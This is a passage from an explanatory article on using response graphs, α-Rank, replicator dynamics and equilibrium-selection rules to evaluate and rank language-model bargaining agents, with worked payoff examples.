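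*Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (2025) constructs a similar set by counting the datasets each algorithm wins, and a winner can be declared when only one algorithm is left. But the algorithm that wins most often may not have the highest average payoff. If one negotiator earns 5 in nine scenarios and nothing in a tenth, and a rival earns 4.9 in all ten, the first negotiator wins nine times. Its average is only 4.5, so the rival is the best response.

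### Nine language-model agents at the bargaining table

*Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining* (Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues, 2025) applied meta-game analysis to language models. Nine language model variants negotiated over how to divide a set of items that each side valued differently. The researchers also found that more strategic guidance in the prompt reduced blatant mistakes.

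They estimated a payoff table from the negotiations, found its equilibria and evaluated how each agent performed at those equilibria. They measured regret, total payoff and fairness, including whether either side would have preferred the other's share, and used the bootstrap to show how uncertain these estimates were.

OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o offered the best balance between total payoff and fairness, and were the hardest to exploit.

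Smithline and colleagues also tested the language models against hand-written strategies and agents trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning). A rigid strategy called Tough revealed systematic weaknesses in the Gemini and Claude models.

A strategy can expose a weakness in another strategy without being a good choice overall. A negotiator that never gives way does well against opponents that concede but gets nothing from those that would rather walk away. Li and Wellman's Tough was the best reply to Soft, but its regret was among the three highest of the 17 methods in both versions of their game. Dropping low-ranked strategies to simplify the graph would remove the evidence of such weaknesses.

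GPT-4o dates from 2024 and o3-mini from early 2025, so the study is more useful as an example of the method than as a guide to current agents. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* covers more than 30 models in over 5,000 games, with up to ten agents at a time. More capable models increased the total value of the outcomes but also took more from weaker opponents, and the shift from fair to exploitative play occurred within the range of today's leading models. Smithline and colleagues' finding that the strongest agents were also among the fairest may therefore not hold for newer models. In one of the three games, a negotiation over treaties, differences in capability disrupted the outcome less. Letting models reason for longer didn't reliably improve their bargaining.

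### What an arrow in 40% of resamples means

Suppose an arrow from agent Z to agent X appears in 400 of 1,000 bootstrap tables. X is a plausible best reply to Z, and may be the leading candidate, but other agents did better in the remaining 600 tables. The analyst shouldn't call X the best reply to Z on this evidence.

How an owner should respond to an arrow depends on the payoffs behind it. If X earns about 5 against Z and three other agents earn about 4.9, the owner can pick any of the four and lose very little. If the estimates are so noisy that X might earn anything from 2 to 8, the choice could matter a great deal and the analyst needs more runs. The arrow looks the same in both cases, so the analyst should label it with the average lead and its margin of error.

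**Near-copies of an agent can also make an arrow weaker.** Suppose X is the best reply to Z in 80% of tables, and the analyst adds a second version of X with a slightly reworded prompt. If both versions earn the same on average, they will split those tables, and each arrow may appear in only about 40% of all tables, even though X is as good a reply as before. Omidshafiei and colleagues found a related effect when they added a copy of Rock to Rock–Paper–Scissors. The copy created an extra cycle, but the original game reappeared when they grouped strategies with similar connections. In a study with several prompts for each model, the analyst can check for this by adding the frequencies of arrows that lead to the same model.

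A frequency of 40% also doesn't mean there is a 40% probability that X is truly best. If two replies are equal, chance will still favour one of them in the original data, and the resamples will repeat that advantage. Across many studies of the same pair, the frequency is about equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100%. About one study in ten would therefore show the same arrow in at least 95% of resampled tables, even though the replies are equal.

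*Using the bootstrap to quantify the authority of an empirical ranking* (2009) shows that in some problems the standard bootstrap gives intervals for ranks whose length is roughly but not exactly right. Drawing fewer results than the original sample contains can correct this, but the analyst must then choose how many to draw.

Making more bootstrap tables doesn't solve any of these problems. With 1,000 tables, a frequency of 40% is already within about 3 percentage points of what unlimited resampling would give. Only new negotiations can provide more information about X.

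### How the choice of agents shapes a cycle

In a cycle among providers, the best reply to each company's agent comes from another company, and following the replies leads back to the start. Such a cycle exists only if all its arrows occur in the same payoff table. A graph of frequencies may appear to show one, but it can't show how often the arrows occur together. Three arrows that each appear in 60% of tables might never appear together, and three that each appear in 80% are guaranteed to appear together in only 40%.

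There is more reason to check a longer cycle when one of its agents often points to itself. Without ties, each agent has only one best reply in a given table, so an agent that is its own best reply can't be part of a longer cycle in that table.

A cycle can also depend on which agent represents each provider. In this invented example, provider A has one model with two prompts, A1 and A2, while providers B and C have one agent each. The table gives the row agent's payoff.

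| Own agent | Against A1 | Against A2 | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3.25 |
| A2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 3.00 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3.25 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3.00 |

A1 has the higher average, so the analyst chooses it to represent provider A. The best reply to A1 is B, the best reply to B is C, and the best reply to C is A1. The graph is a cycle, so there is no pure equilibrium. If A2 represents provider A instead, the best reply to B is still C, but the best reply to both C and A2 is A2. The cycle is gone, and it is an equilibrium for both players to use A2.

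With all four agents in the table, the graph contains both the cycle and the arrow from A2 to itself. Choosing only the best agents hid this stable alternative, although the cycle it showed was real. It also made a difference between two prompts look like a fact about three companies. One way to test a cycle among providers is to replace each provider's agent with the runner-up and see whether the cycle remains.

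Using the same data to choose the agents and draw the arrows introduces a further bias, known as the winner's curse. If seven prompts for a model were equally good and their estimates were independent, the one with the highest average would still look about 1.35 standard errors better than it was. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* corrects for this by adjusting the confidence intervals. A simpler solution is to choose each provider's agent using half of the bargaining situations and draw the arrows using the other half, although this leaves only half the data for the graph.

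## Predicting long-run behaviour from the graph

A response graph shows single changes, but an analyst usually wants to know where a series of them leads. If owners keep making profitable changes one at a time, they eventually enter a sink component and can't leave it. Every finite game has at least one sink component, and the negotiation game has three, each a single pure equilibrium.

### Finding the sink components

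In a small game, an analyst can find the sinks by following arrows on paper. For larger ones, Hakim and colleagues reach their near-linear running time by leaving out most of the arrows:

1. For each player and each combination of the others' strategies, sort the player's strategies by payoff.
2. Draw an arrow from each profile only to the next-best one in its list. The longer jumps add no new destinations, because a chain of short steps gets to the same place. Ties need an extra arrow back.
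3. Group together the profiles that can reach one another, using a standard graph algorithm.
4. Keep the groups that no arrow leaves.

For two owners choosing among 13 models, step 2 reduces 2,028 arrows to 312 if there are no ties.

This speed depends on having the full payoff table. A graphical game is a compact description that lists, for each player, only the few others who affect its payoff. Suppose 100 owners each choose between two agents, and each owner's payoff depends on three others. The description needs only 1,600 payoffs, but the game has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ profiles. Hakim and colleagues point out that finding the sinks of such games is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a moderate amount of memory. No known method is fast in every case. Games with interchangeable agents are much easier, because the analyst can draw the graph using only the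 distinct profiles.

### Where a random walk ends

When a game has several sinks, the analyst can calculate how likely each one is. The simplest model is a random walk that starts at a random profile and follows arrows at random until it reaches a sink. Let h(p) be the chance that a walk from profile p ends at Fair–Fair. It is 1 at Fair–Fair and 0 at the other two equilibria. Everywhere else, it is the average of h over the profiles that the arrows from p lead to.

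| Starting profile | Arrows lead to | Chance of ending at Fair–Fair |
|---|---|---|
| Fair–Fair | none | 1 |
| Tough–Soft | none | 0 |
| Soft–Tough | none | 0 |
| Fair–Soft | Tough–Soft, Fair–Fair | (0 + 1) / 2 = 1/2 |
| Soft–Fair | Soft–Tough, Fair–Fair | (0 + 1) / 2 = 1/2 |
| Tough–Fair | Fair–Fair, Soft–Fair, Tough–Soft | (1 + 1/2 + 0) / 3 = 1/2 |
| Fair–Tough | Fair–Fair, Fair–Soft, Soft–Tough | (1 + 1/2 + 0) / 3 = 1/2 |
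| Tough–Tough | Fair–Tough, Soft–Tough, Tough–Fair, Tough–Soft | (1/2 + 0 + 1/2 + 0) / 4 = 1/4 |
| Soft–Soft | Fair–Soft, Tough–Soft, Soft–Fair, Soft–Tough | (1/2 + 0 + 1/2 + 0) / 4 = 1/4 |

The last column adds up to 3.5. Dividing by the nine starting profiles gives 0.39, so the walk ends at Fair–Fair 39% of the time and at one of the two pairings of Tough with Soft 61% of the time.

The figure for Fair–Fair depends slightly on the rule for choosing arrows. It falls to 35% under the rule Hakim and colleagues use, which makes each change more likely in proportion to the gain it brings, and to 33% if owners only switch to their best response. The starting point matters far more. A market where everyone already uses Fair stays at Fair–Fair, while one that starts at Tough–Tough reaches it only a quarter of the time.

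The treatment of ties can also change the prediction. If Soft tied with Fair against a Fair opponent and the analyst drew no arrow for the tie, the walk would end at Fair–Fair 20% of the time. Hakim and colleagues instead let the walk cross a tie with a vanishingly small probability, so it would eventually leave Fair–Fair and end at a Tough–Soft pairing. The long-run chance of Fair–Fair would then be zero, even though a market might stay there for years.

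### A sink that is a cycle

In 1964, Lloyd Shapley published a game whose only sink is a cycle. In this version, both players choose A, B or C, and each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 |
| **B** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **C** | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both players choose the same strategy, they earn nothing, and either can gain by switching. From any other profile, exactly one change is profitable. Starting from A–B, the column player switches to C to earn 2, the row player responds by switching to B, and the two keep alternating, so play moves through A–B, A–C, B–C, B–A, C–A, C–B and back to A–B. No arrow leads from these six profiles to any other.

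In the game's only Nash equilibrium, both players choose each strategy a third of the time. They match in a third of their encounters, and their payoffs add up to 2 on average. On the cycle, they never match and their payoffs always add up to 3. Biggar and Shames argue that the sink is the sharper prediction because it rules out the three matching profiles, which the equilibrium allows.

Shapley used the game to show that fictitious play, a natural way of learning in which each player chooses the best response to the opponent's past behaviour, can fail to reach equilibrium. Play that starts near the equilibrium spirals away from it and towards the six-profile cycle. In a market of AI agents, a sink like this would mean that no choice of agents lasts, but the analyst could still predict which pairings will recur.

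### α-Rank and selection pressure

*α-Rank* (Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2019) bases its random walk on a model of evolution. Each player's role has its own population of m individuals, such as 50 buyers and 50 sellers, and everyone in a population starts with the same strategy. Occasionally one individual tries a different strategy. Others in the same population may copy it, and eventually either everyone uses the new strategy or nobody does. *α-Rank* assumes that new strategies appear so rarely that at most one population is changing at any time.

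*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* gives the probability of moving from profile s to profile σ, which differs from s only in player k's strategy:

C(s, σ) = η × [1 − exp(−α(Mᵏ(σ) − Mᵏ(s)))] / [1 − exp(−αm(Mᵏ(σ) − Mᵏ(s)))]

- Mᵏ(s) and Mᵏ(σ) are player k's payoffs before and after the change.
- m is the number of individuals in each population.
- α is the selection pressure, or "selection intensity" in *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025). It sets how strongly payoffs influence copying.
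- η is 1 divided by the number of one-player changes available from s. The negotiation game has four from every profile, so η is 1/4.

If the two payoffs are equal, the probability is η/m. With whatever probability is left over, the walk stays at s.

Apart from η, the formula gives the chance that a new strategy takes over its population. With 50 individuals, the chances are:

| Selection pressure α | New strategy earns 1 more | New strategy earns 1 less |
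|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 2.5% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 9.6% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 63% | about 3 × 10⁻²⁰ % |

When the selection pressure α is very low, payoffs hardly matter and a new strategy spreads only by luck. As α grows, profitable changes become certain to spread once someone tries them and losing changes never spread, so the walk follows only the arrows of the response graph. Since α multiplies the payoff difference, measuring payoffs in cents instead of dollars has the same effect as making α a hundred times larger. Readers therefore need the payoff units as well as α to know how strong the selection is.

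### Why several sinks need a perturbation

With infinite α, a walk that enters a sink stays there. When a game has several sinks, like the three in the negotiation game, the long-run share of time the walk spends at each profile depends on where it started, so there is no single ranking. α-Rank avoids this by allowing a small chance of losing changes, either by keeping α large but finite or by adding small probabilities to the infinite-α version. The walk can then leave every sink, so its long-run shares no longer depend on the start, though they do depend on which losing changes the analyst allows.

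When α is large but finite, the walk is far more likely to accept a small loss than a big one, so it usually leaves a sink through the switch that loses the least. At Fair–Fair, either owner can switch to Soft and lose 1. At Tough–Soft, the owner with the Soft agent can switch to Fair and lose 1. Following these switches to where they lead gives each of the three equilibria a one-third share in the limit.

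With an infinite α and equal perturbations, every strategy change that lowers an agent's payoff has the same tiny probability, however large the loss. The process then spends 3/7 of the time at Fair–Fair and 2/7 at each of the other two equilibria. Under the other perturbation, the same payoff table gives a three-way tie.

The finite version is also very sensitive to payoff errors. If Soft earned 2.5 against Fair instead of 3, no arrow would change, and the random walk from a random start would still reach Fair–Fair 39% of the time. But the smallest payoff loss from leaving Fair–Fair would rise to 1.5, while it would stay at 1 for the others. With α at 1 and 50 individuals, the finite version would then spend practically all its time at Fair–Fair, where before there was a tie.

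The ranking among the sinks also calls for caution because it depends on events too rare to expect within any market's lifetime. At that setting, a change that lowers the payoff by 1 takes over about three times in 10²² attempts. For an analyst who wants to know where owners will be in a year, the chance of reaching each sink from the current profile is probably more useful. α-Rank is better suited to ranking agents, which is what Omidshafiei and colleagues designed it to do.

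### Do the arrows predict learning?

A random walk moves from one pure profile to another, but learners usually change gradually and at the same time. The replicator dynamic is the standard model of this. For each role, it follows the share xₛ of the population that uses each strategy s:

rate of change of xₛ = xₛ × (payoff of s − average payoff in that role)

Under the replicator equation, strategies that do better than average spread, and the others shrink. The same equation describes a single learner who shifts probability towards strategies that have done well. It belongs to a family of learning rules called follow-the-regularised-leader. These rules track the total payoff each strategy would have earned and favour the strategies with high totals, while a penalty called the regulariser keeps the learner from committing to one strategy too quickly.

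An attractor is a region that play moves into from anywhere nearby and then doesn't leave. In 2019, Christos Papadimitriou and Georgios Piliouras suggested that the sink components of the response graph could stand in for the attractors of the replicator dynamic. If they were right, an analyst could use the arrows alone to predict where learning settles, without simulating it.

Biggar and Shames (2022), in *The Replicator Dynamic, Chain Components and the Response Graph*, proved half of this by showing that every attractor of the replicator dynamic contains at least one sink component. Their proof uses the fact that an attractor can't lie entirely among profiles where everyone mixes all their strategies. It has to include profiles where some strategies go unused, and from there some pure profiles. Between two neighbouring pure profiles, the replicator dynamic moves in the direction of the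 arrow, so the attractor also includes everything the arrows lead to from those pure profiles. Biggar and Shames conjectured that each attractor contains exactly one sink component, and noted that a proof would greatly strengthen the case for α-Rank.

### Two sinks in one attractor

The conjecture turned out to be false. *Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games* (Biggar and Papadimitriou, 2025) gives a counterexample, a three-player game with two sinks and a learning path from one to the other. The path runs through a part of the game where each player has two strategies, old and new. There, every player earns 1 if an odd number of players use the new strategy, and 0 otherwise.

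If all three players start with the old strategy, any one of them can gain by switching. After that, another switch would make the number of players using the new strategy even and lower the payoff of the player who made it by 1. So no path of arrows leads from all-old to all-new, although both players and outsiders might prefer to call all-new stable because everyone earns 1 there.

Gradual learning can get through. Suppose each player uses the new strategy with probability w. The other two both use the old one with probability (1 − w)², which makes the new strategy worth 1 more. They both use the new one with probability w², which has the same effect. They differ with probability 2w(1 − w), which makes the new strategy worth 1 less. The expected gain from using it is

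(1 − w)² + w² − 2w(1 − w) = (1 − 2w)²

This is never negative. Starting just above 0, w rises towards 1/2, where the gain is zero and learning stalls. Any small push beyond 1/2 then makes w rise to 1. An attractor must contain every state that such pushes can lead to, so any attractor that includes all-old also includes all-new. In the full game, all-old belongs to one sink and all-new to the other, so both sinks lie in the same attractor.

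The all-old profile belongs to a sink, but within a smaller part of the game all the players want to move away from it. Biggar and Papadimitriou call such a profile a local source. They proved that a sink with a local source never exactly matches an attractor, and they used a chain of local sources to build a two-player counterexample as well.

### When the arrows are enough

Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *What Preferences Can—and Cannot—Predict in Multi-Agent Online Learning*, worked out when the arrows are enough to predict long-run behaviour for the whole family of regularised learning rules. They are enough for subgames, which are the sets of profiles that remain when each player is limited to some of their strategies. If no arrow leaves a subgame, play that starts nearby moves into it and stays, whatever the sizes of the payoffs. For example, suppose buyers use models A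 and B and sellers use models A and C. If buyers and sellers in all four pairings would lose by switching to a model outside their side's two, learning that starts close to this market will move into it and stay.

A pure equilibrium with no ties is a subgame with one profile, so all three equilibria of the negotiation game are attractors. The game has no cycles, so every attractor contains at least one of them. Abbadi and colleagues also cite a result on games with many players and few strategies each. Almost all such games that have a pure equilibrium have a route of arrows from every profile to a pure equilibrium. This is encouraging for large markets, but like the earlier results on random games, it may not carry over to related language models.

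The arrows are also enough when a sink is a single cycle. In *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games*, Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) proved that any such cycle is an attractor of the replicator dynamic and is stable under best-response dynamics, a continuous version of fictitious play. Shapley's cycle would therefore remain stable if some of the 2s in the table became 20s, as long as no arrow changed direction.

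### A sink that learning leaves

For other sinks, long-run behaviour can depend on the sizes of the payoffs. Abbadi and colleagues show this with a three-player game. Player 1 chooses Front or Back, player 2 chooses Left or Right, and player 3 chooses Top or Bottom. Seven of the eight profiles form the only sink. The eighth, Back–Left–Bottom, has no arrows leading to it, so a random walk that starts elsewhere never reaches it.

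While player 3 chooses Top, the other two are playing Matching Pennies, and their equilibrium is to mix their strategies half and half. Player 3's payoffs are:

| Choices of players 1 and 2 | Top | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Front, Left | 0 | 10 |
| Front, Right | 0 | 0 |
| Back, Left | 1 | 0 |
| Back, Right | 1 | 0 |
| Average if both mix evenly | 0.5 | 2.5 |

Against an even mix, Bottom earns player 3 an average of 2 more than Top, so player 3 starts to use it. The others are still mixing, so they sometimes choose Back and Left while player 3 chooses Bottom. Play has then left the region that the sink covers, no matter how close to that region it started. This happens under every learning rule in the family. The arrows don't show it because they compare player 3's options against one fixed pair of choices at a time. If the payoff of 10 were 1 instead, every arrow would stay the same, but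 Bottom would average only 0.25 against an even mix, and player 3 would have no reason to leave Top.

**A condition on payoffs rules out this kind of escape.** Take a profile p inside the set and a profile q outside it. For each player, calculate what they would gain at p by switching alone to their strategy in q, then add up the gains:

Φ(p, q) = Σᵢ [uᵢ(qᵢ, p₋ᵢ) − uᵢ(p)]

Abbadi and colleagues call a set resilient to aggregate deviations if this sum is zero or less for every p inside the set and every q outside it. If no arrow leaves such a set, it is also an attractor of the replicator dynamic. If every sum is strictly negative, the result extends to many of the other regularised learning rules.

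The seven-profile sink fails the test. Let p be Front–Left–Top and q be Back–Left–Bottom. Player 1 would lose 1 by switching to Back, player 2 plays Left in both profiles, and player 3 would gain 10 by switching to Bottom, so the sum is 9. In Shapley's game, let p be A–B and q be C–C. The row player would lose 1 by switching to C and the column player would gain 1, so the sum is zero. None of the other sums is positive, so Shapley's cycle passes the test.

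The test takes little computation once the payoff table is finished, but noisy payoffs require a margin for error. If each payoff could be off by ε, each player's gain could be off by 2ε, and the sum for three players by 6ε. Some stable subgames fail the test, so failing it doesn't prove that a set is unstable. When a set fails, the analyst can simulate the learning from many starting points and see where it goes.

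Even a correct attractor can be a vague prediction. Abbadi and colleagues plot four games that have the same arrows but differ in a single payoff. The whole game is the only attractor in each, yet learning ends up in different places.

### Which real changes look like this

These results describe idealised processes. Omidshafiei and colleagues tested α-Rank on programs that play Go, soccer and poker, and the later papers are mainly theoretical. Whether the predictions apply to deployed agents depends on who is making changes and what they are changing.

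**Owners switching models** are the closest match to the random walk, since one owner can change agents while the others keep theirs. But the walk assumes that owners recognise a profitable change, and they may not. In Project Deal, owners rated their deals about equally whether they had the stronger or the weaker model. If owners instead copy whatever seems to work for others, α-Rank's population model describes them better. It assumes that the market settles on one agent before anyone tries the next, which is doubtful if new models arrive faster than owners switch.

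The prediction also depends on whether the same owners take both sides of a deal. The response graph treats the two sides as separate roles. If buyers and sellers are different people, the equilibrium mix of 60% Tough and 40% Soft is unstable. A few more Tough sellers make Soft better for buyers, and as buyers switch to Soft, Tough becomes better for sellers, until all the sellers are Tough and all the buyers are Soft. If everyone both buys and sells with the same agent, the 60–40 mix is stable under the replicator dynamic. An analyst who used the two-role graph for such a market would predict a split between buyers and sellers that cannot happen.

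**Developers retraining models** may look more like regularised learning, since training shifts a model gradually towards behaviour that scored well. The comparison holds only if the score is the owner's payoff against the agents now in the market, and developers often train for something else. A release also changes every copy at once, so a developer that supplied both sides of the negotiation game could move the market straight from Tough–Tough to Soft–Soft, and the graph has no arrow for that move. If no existing strategy describes the new version's behaviour, the table needs a new row for it.

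**Agents that adapt within a conversation** don't move along the graph, because their adaptation is part of their strategy and already counted in the payoff. However, an agent that remembers deals from earlier conversations and adjusts to them could behave somewhat like a player in fictitious play, provided it meets similar opponents often enough to learn what works.

### When many change at once

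If several players follow their arrows at the same time, they may not gain. For example, in a large market that is half Tough and half Soft, an owner with a Soft agent gains 0.5 by being the only one to switch to Tough. If all the owners with Soft agents switch, everyone earns 0.

Simultaneous changes can also prevent a market from reaching a sink. In the negotiation game, suppose both owners switch to their best response at the same moment, each assuming the other will not change. From Tough–Tough they both move to Soft, and from Soft–Soft they both move back to Tough. Tough–Fair and Fair–Soft alternate in the same way, as do Fair–Tough and Soft–Fair. None of the six non-equilibrium profiles ever leads to an equilibrium, although the response graph has no cycles and play would reach an equilibrium from any of them if just one owner switched to a best response.

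Staggered updates fix this particular problem. If each owner independently has an even chance of reconsidering each round, half the time exactly one of them moves, and that move always reaches an equilibrium. The market settles after two rounds on average. Real owners are more likely to move together when they have a common reason to, such as a new release, a price change or a widely read ranking. After such an event, the analyst should take the market's current profile as a new starting point and follow the arrows again.

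## Choosing among several equilibria

When a game has several equilibria, an analyst who wants a single prediction needs a rule for choosing one. Different rules can select completely different equilibria, and some rules' selections change if the analyst adds a copy of an agent already in the payoff table.

The negotiation game has seven equilibria. Two are the pairings of Tough with Soft. In another two, one owner mixes Tough and Fair evenly while the other mixes Fair and Soft evenly. The remaining three are symmetric, meaning that both owners use the same mix, so they can also describe a market in which everyone buys and sells with the same agent. To find them, let t, f and s be the shares of Tough, Fair and Soft agents. Then:

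- Tough earns 2f + 6s
- Fair earns t + 4f + 4s
- Soft earns 2t + 3f + 3s

In a symmetric equilibrium, all the agents in use earn the same amount, and no unused agent would earn more.

**All Fair** is the familiar Fair–Fair equilibrium, with a payoff of 4.

**When only Tough and Soft are played**, they earn the same if 6s = 2t + 3s. This gives the earlier mix of 60% Tough and 40% Soft, in which both earn 2.4 and Fair would earn 2.2.

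An equilibrium with **all three agents** exists at only one point. Since f + s = 1 − t, Fair earns 4 − 3t and Soft earns 3 − t. These are equal when t is 50%, and both are then 2.5. Tough also earns 2.5 if 2f + 6s = 2.5, which gives 12.5% Fair and 37.5% Soft.

An equilibrium can't mix Fair with only Tough or only Soft, because Fair earns more than Tough when no one plays Soft and more than Soft when no one plays Tough.

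### The most mixed equilibrium is unstable

Entropy measures how evenly a mix is spread and equals −Σ x log₂ x, where x is each agent's share. It is 0 bits for all Fair, 0.97 for the 60–40 mix and 1.41 for the mix of all three, so the maximum-entropy rule selects the mix of all three.

An adapting population would leave that mix after the slightest disturbance. Suppose a few owners switch from Soft to Fair, so the shares become 50% Tough, 15% Fair and 35% Soft. Tough now earns 2.4 while the others still earn 2.5, so Tough loses share. Once Tough has less than half the market, Fair earns more than Soft and keeps growing until everyone uses it. If the owners had switched from Fair to Soft instead, leaving 10% Fair and 40% Soft, Tough would earn 2.6 and grow to more than half the market. Soft would then earn more than Fair, and the market would end at the 60–40 mix.

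Li and Wellman prefer high-entropy equilibria for a different purpose, scoring agents by their regret against equilibrium opponents. They acknowledge that the scores depend on which equilibrium they use, and they prefer a more varied one because it tests an agent against a wider range of rational opponents. They add that an analyst who has reason to expect opponents with particular flaws should measure regret against those opponents.

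But the maximum-entropy rule can give every agent the same score. Against all Fair, Tough has a regret of 2 and Soft a regret of 1. Against the 60–40 mix, Fair has a regret of 0.2. Against the maximum-entropy mix, all three have zero regret, as every agent in an equilibrium mix does.

### What each rule assumes

| Rule | Result among the three symmetric equilibria | When it makes sense as a prediction |
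|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 50% Tough, 12.5% Fair, 37.5% Soft | Something keeps the market varied |
| Average over equilibria | 37% Tough, 37.5% Fair, 26% Soft | Each equilibrium is equally likely |
| Highest total payoff | All Fair | Owners can agree on where to go |
| Risk dominance | All Fair | Owners choose without knowing what others expect |
| Largest starting region | All Fair | The market starts at a random mix and adapts |
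| Report all | All three | No assumption about how owners chose |

**Averaging** the equilibria suits an analyst who wants an expected payoff but has no idea which equilibrium will occur, and Shapira and colleagues do this in their study of model releases. Here the average payoff is about 2.97. The averaged mix is not itself an equilibrium, because an owner facing it would gain 0.29 by always using Fair. The average also depends on which equilibria the solver found.

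Choosing the equilibrium with the highest total payoff assumes that somebody can coordinate the owners, such as a marketplace that recommends a default agent. This rule gives little guidance about owners stuck at the 60–40 mix, where anyone who switches to Fair on their own loses 0.2. It also leaves a tie between Fair–Fair and the two pairings of Tough with Soft, which all total 8.

Risk dominance, which John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten developed, favours the equilibrium that is safest for players who are unsure which one the others will play. In a rough version of the test, each owner assumes that the opponent is equally likely to be playing any of the three symmetric equilibria. Fair then earns 2.90 on average, the 60–40 mix 2.43 and the mix of all three 2.50.

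The limiting logit equilibrium, a related rule, starts with owners who choose at random and gradually makes them more sensitive to payoffs. At each stage, each agent's share is proportional to exp(payoff/τ), where τ is the amount of noise. The rule follows the resulting mix as τ falls to zero. In the negotiation game, it starts from equal thirds, where Fair already earns the most, and ends with every owner choosing Fair.

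The size of an equilibrium's starting region is the share of all possible mixes from which adaptation leads to that equilibrium. Wellman and colleagues report that Phelps and co-authors used this measure in 2010 to assess the fitness of trading strategies. Under the replicator dynamic, about 80% of starting mixes in the negotiation game lead to all Fair and about 20% to the 60–40 mix. The maximum-entropy mix lies on the boundary between the two regions. These figures are for a market where everyone takes both sides. In the two-role graph, the two sides could settle on different agents, so the random walk reached Fair–Fair only 39% of the time.

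Real markets don't start at random mixes, though, so the analyst should use the market's current mix if it is known. A market with 5% Fair agents and the rest split evenly between Tough and Soft would move to the 60–40 mix, even though a larger region of starting mixes leads to all Fair. If the current mix is unknown, reporting all the equilibria with their payoffs is safer than choosing one, but larger games may have too many to list.

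### How a copy changes the answer

Another weakness of most of these rules is that they depend on how many versions of each agent the analyst enters. Average scores show this most clearly. In the negotiation game, Fair has the highest average, but adding a second copy of Soft puts Tough first, because Tough's average then counts its best match-up twice.

| Agent | Average with one Soft | Average with two Softs |
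|---|---|---|
| Tough | 2.67 | 3.50 |
| Fair | 3.00 | 3.25 |
| Soft | 2.67 | 2.75 |

A developer could improve its product's result by entering several versions of an agent that the product beats, even though no agent's behaviour has changed. This could also happen by accident when a study includes five prompts for one model and one for another.

Copies can also change which equilibrium has the highest entropy. With four identical Fair agents in the table, all Fair can spread its probability over four rows, which raises its entropy from 0 to 2 bits. The entropy of the mix of all three rises only from 1.41 to 1.66 bits, because just an eighth of the mix is Fair. The maximum-entropy rule would then pick all Fair, and the predicted payoff would rise from 2.5 to 4.

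Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) show in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* that giving each player one copy of an action can change which equilibrium has the highest entropy. They use Chicken, a game in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or go straight. Both get 0 if they both swerve and −12 if they both go straight. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. In the maximum-entropy equilibrium, each driver swerves with probability 11/12. If both drivers get a second, identical way to go straight and use the two equally often, this equilibrium instead has the lowest entropy, at 0.99 bits for the two drivers together, compared with 1 bit for the equilibria in which one always swerves and the other never does.

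### Nash averaging

The maximum-entropy rule came into use partly because it does handle copies in one class of games. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018), by David Balduzzi and co-authors, introduced Nash averaging to rank agents without redundant tests distorting the results. The method treats evaluation as a game in which one player picks an agent and the other picks a task the agent will do badly on. An agent's score is its average result on the tasks in the maximum-entropy equilibrium. If someone adds a copy of a task, the two copies share the original's probability, and no agent's score changes.

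This works because one player's gain is the other's loss. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023), by Marc Lanctot and co-authors, explains why the choice is unique. In such two-player games, any mixture of a player's equilibrium strategies is also an equilibrium strategy, and any equilibrium strategy for one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy for the other. The equilibria therefore form a single connected set, and exactly one of them has the highest entropy.

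Neither property holds in the negotiation game. The point halfway between all Fair and the 60–40 mix is not an equilibrium, because Fair earns 3.1 there, while Soft earns 2.7 and Tough 2.2. If the first owner follows the Tough–Soft equilibrium and the second follows Soft–Tough, both send Tough and earn nothing. Nash averaging's protection against copies doesn't extend to bargaining agents, because they can both gain from a deal.

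### Two rules that ignore copies

In 2025, two groups with overlapping members at Google DeepMind published rules that handle copies in games where both sides can gain. Liu and colleagues still choose an equilibrium but change the starting point. The path to the limiting logit equilibrium normally starts with the same probability on every row, so copies of Soft shift the start towards Soft. With enough copies, the path in the negotiation game ends at the 60–40 mix instead of all Fair.

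Their solution is a measure called affinity entropy, which accounts for similarity between strategies. For each pair of strategies, it averages the squared difference between their payoffs against randomly chosen opponents. Two strategies are copies if this average is zero. The starting point that maximises affinity entropy gives each set of copies the same total probability, however many members it has. With two Softs, Tough and Fair get a third each and the two Softs share the remaining third, and the path then leads to the same equilibrium as before.

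Liu and colleagues tested the rule on 17 language models and 500 user prompts, with a Gemini model judging which answers were better. In their game, two players pick models to compete against each other, and a third picks a prompt and is rewarded when it separates the two models. They then added copies of prompts chosen to hurt the top-ranked model, Gemini 1.5 Pro. The model dropped well down the ranking under Elo, the rating system used in chess, once they had added 250 of these prompts, but it stayed first under their rule even with 500. The judge may have favoured its own family, so the stability of the ranking matters more than the order of the models.

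For the same game, Liu and colleagues computed 128 mixed equilibria with a regret of at most 0.01, and each gave the models different ratings. Their rule picked the equilibrium that turned out to be the least risky of the 128 in a test where players gradually revised their beliefs about which equilibrium the others would play.

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid choosing an equilibrium at all. They use coarse correlated equilibria, which allow a coordinator to draw a whole profile at random and tell each player what to do. The drawing is an equilibrium if no player would do better on average by ignoring the coordinator and always using one fixed strategy. A strategy's deviation rating is the average change in payoff for a player who does that. The calculation works as follows:

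1. Find the way of drawing profiles that makes the most tempting deviation as unattractive as possible.
2. Record the ratings of the strategies that prevent any further improvement, and fix them.
3. Repeat for the remaining strategies until all have a rating.

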